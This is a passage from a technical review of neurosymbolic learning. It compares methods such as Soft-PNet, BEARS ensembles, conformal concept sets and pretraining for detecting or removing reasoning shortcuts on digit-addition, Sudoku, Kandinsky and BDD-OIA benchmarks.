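Soft-PNet replaces the logical loss with a list of digit pairs for each sum. For two images labelled with the sum 10, it keeps several pairs from the list and weights them by how well they match the prototypes. If the weights are 0.7 for (4, 6), 0.2 for (9, 1) and 0.1 for (5, 5), the training target for the first image assigns those probabilities to 4, 9 and 5, respectively. Training the network towards this target shifts the prototypes, which changes the weights. Random changes to the candidate pairs are meant to help the method recover from a poor start.

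The OOD accuracy of 93 percent matches what correct addition would give, because two digits that are each right 96.4 percent of the time are both right 93 percent of the time. Better concepts therefore transferred to new sums almost exactly as expected from the two-step design.

The older prototype method got 85 percent of digits right here, compared with 98 percent in its original paper. The different test pairs can't explain the drop, since a network that processes each image separately should recognize a 4 equally well next to any digit. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* attributes the large spread in results to seeds that collapsed into shortcuts. If so, one image per digit doesn't reliably prevent shortcuts, and the result depends on training details that differ between the two papers.

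The 2026 paper's conclusion that prototypes and the list of candidate solutions are both necessary is too strong. On small Sudoku boards with handwritten digits, the older method read 98.8 percent of digits correctly without such a list, compared with 98.6 percent for Soft-PNet. Removing the random changes from Soft-PNet also made almost no difference there. The labeled images probably mattered most. A valid Sudoku stays valid if its four digits are consistently swapped for one another, so 24 ways of reading the digits fit the board labels, however many boards the training set contains. Without labeled images, soft grounding got 76 percent of the boards right but only 32 percent of the digits.

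The evidence for prototypes is weaker on real photographs. For BDD-OIA, *Right for the Right Reasons* uses 126 annotated images, and the concept F1 of DeepProbLog rises from 0.08 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Collapse falls from 0.82 to 0.35, but label F1 also falls, from 0.61 to 0.41. The annotations partly explain these weak results. Some frames show pedestrians crossing in front of a car stopped at a red light. The annotators did not mark these pedestrians because the light was the reason for stopping, so a model that detected all pedestrians would lose points.

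The method also depends on having a labeled example of nearly every concept. On Kand-Logic, it raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.25 to 0.94, but the score was only 0.65 when one concept lacked a labeled example and 0.42 when two did.

### Reporting the ambiguity

If nobody can supply labels or more combinations, a model's probabilities can still show which of its concepts are uncertain. MNIST-Half has two shortcuts, which read the digits 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3 or as 4, 1 and 2. A network that has learned either one misreads all three digits with near certainty. If we average three networks, one for each shortcut and one for the correct solution, the true digit has a probability of one third for every image of a 2, 3 or 4. The average doesn't identify the correct solution, and its best guess for a 2 is no better than chance among three values. But its uncertainty is limited to the digits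 that the shortcuts misread, because all three solutions read 0 and 1 correctly.

For the training pair 2 + 3, the three networks compute 2 + 3, 3 + 2 and 4 + 1, so their average still gives the label 5 a probability of 1. For the unseen pair 2 + 2, they get 4, 6 and 8, so the average gives each a probability of one third. The model's confidence is therefore high for sums that the training data determine and low for the rest.

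BEARS builds such an ensemble by training networks one after another. For network number t with concept predictions p_t, training maximizes

$$\log p_t(y \mid x; K) + \gamma_1\, \mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t \,\Big\|\, \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j\Big) + \gamma_2\, H(p_t)$$

The first term is the usual fit to the labels. The second measures how much the new network's concepts differ from the average of the ensemble so far, and the third rewards uncertainty within the new network. The two γ values weight the last two terms. Finding every solution could require an enormous ensemble, but Marconato and colleagues point out that even two networks help if they disagree about the ambiguous concepts. Training time grows in proportion to the number of networks.

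They measured the result with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. It is zero if predictions with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. For DeepProbLog on MNIST-Half, the errors were:

| Method | Concepts, familiar pairs | Concepts, unseen pairs | Labels, familiar pairs | Labels, unseen pairs |
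|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| BEARS | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

The first row also shows why label confidence can't be used to detect shortcuts. On familiar pairs, the label predictions are almost perfectly calibrated, while the concept predictions are badly overconfident. The Laplace approximation varies the weights around one trained network, so it mostly covers a single solution. A deep ensemble trains several networks, but its incentive for diversity doesn't depend on the rule, so they can all learn the same shortcut.

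BEARS still has a considerable error, well above that of the ideal average. Marconato and colleagues count the ensemble's uncertainty about every digit except 0 as a success, since they consider only 0 unambiguous. But for a network that reads the images separately, the training pairs also determine the 1, so the ensemble doesn't need to be uncertain about it. On BDD-OIA, the error over all concepts together fell from 0.84 to 0.58.

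The uncertainty can guide which objects to label next. Starting from ten labeled red squares in a Kandinsky task, Marconato and colleagues repeatedly requested labels for the objects whose concepts were most uncertain. Using BEARS's uncertainty, concept accuracy exceeded 90 percent after 50 requests. Using plain DeepProbLog's uncertainty worked no better than choosing objects at random, and both leveled off at around 75 percent. In MNIST-EvenOdd, the members of an ideal ensemble would give the same predictions for all even digits once the 4 was labeled, so the next request would be for an odd digit rather than an 8.

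### Why one network cannot do the same

Training one network that is uncertain in the right way would take less compute than training an ensemble. But a network that classifies the two images independently can't have the right kind of uncertainty, because splitting its probability between several values for each digit also gives some probability to wrong sums. Each member of the ensemble predicts both digits together, so a member that classifies the 2 in 2 + 3 as a 4 also classifies the 3 as a 1.

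Van Krieken and colleagues proved in 2025 that a model that assumes concepts are independent cannot represent uncertainty over certain concept combinations. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* describes separate, independent classifiers for each concept as common practice, so the limitation isn't specific to DeepProbLog.

Neurosymbolic diffusion models, which van Krieken and colleagues also introduced in 2025, drop this assumption for the prediction as a whole. They fill in the concepts over several steps, so a later choice can depend on an earlier one. If such a model first labels the 2 as a 4, it can then choose 1 for the other image, so one model can cover several solutions and still get the sum right. It has no more information about the true digits than an ordinary network does, so it can at best be uncertain where the ordinary network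 is wrong.

### Sets of possible digits

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. It needs a calibration set of labeled examples not used in training. For each example, it records how little probability the model gave to the true answer. It then picks a threshold that would have included the true answer often enough, and applies it to new inputs.

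COCOCO, the method in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, builds conformal sets for both concepts and labels, then makes them agree. Suppose the task is to add the digits in two images. The first digit could be a 4 or a 9, the second is a 6, and the set of sums is {10, 11}. The digits allow only 10 and 15, so the method removes 11 from the sums. It also removes the 9, because no remaining sum fits it, leaving the digits (4, 6) and the sum 10. One such revision is always enough. If each digit set contains the true digit at least 95 percent of the time, both sets contain their true digits at least 90 percent of the time.

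The guarantee holds even for a model with a shortcut, but the sets can become very large. If a network classifies every 4 as a 7 with probability 0.99, it gives the true digit almost no probability. The threshold then has to admit very unlikely digits, so the sets may contain nearly all ten. Such large sets at least show users that the model can't identify the digit reliably. COCOCO also lets users limit the size of the sets, and then aims for the highest coverage possible within that limit.

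Two requirements limit how much calibration helps in a restricted-support test. First, the calibration examples must come from the same distribution as the new ones. A shortcut gets the sums right on familiar pairs, so calibrating on those pairs may produce small sets of sums that miss the answer on unseen pairs. Second, calibrating the concepts requires concept labels. In MNIST-EvenOdd, anyone with labels for a few hundred digits could have trained on two of them and, in principle, removed the ambiguity.

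### What pretraining brings in

Pretraining can remove the problem. A network that has already learned to read digits from labeled MNIST images will add all 84 unseen pairs correctly, provided that training on the sums doesn't make it misread digits. There is little reason it would, because the intended reading already fits every training sum. The network would do equally well after training on a single pair or on none.

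Such a score measures how well the network learned digits earlier and how much of that it retained. This is useful for someone who wants a working digit reader, but it doesn't show whether the training method can cope with missing combinations, since the pretraining supplied exactly the information that the restricted support withheld. The pretrained baselines with ten labeled images are an intermediate case, because their initial digit reader was weak and training on the sums could still pull it towards a shortcut.

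On more realistic tasks, it is hard to avoid using information from outside the task's own training data. The BDD-OIA models in *Right for the Right Reasons* use features from an object detector trained first on labeled everyday photographs and then on road scenes. Their concept scores were still low, which shows that useful features alone don't tie a concept's name to the right output. The rsbench experiments support this conclusion with a network that used CLIP features, although its low concept score was estimated indirectly.

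A pretrained vision-language model, which links images to text, could go further and supply the names. If correct, its labels would remove shortcuts just as human labels do. Random mistakes would do limited harm, because they would conflict with the sums and with one another. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous in this task, because the digits that people and networks easily confuse, such as 4 and 9, 3 and 8, or 2 and 7, are the ones that trade places in the complete exchange. If a vision-language model labeled every 4 as a 9 and every 9 as a 4, all eight equations of MNIST-EvenOdd would still have a solution that makes every training sum correct.
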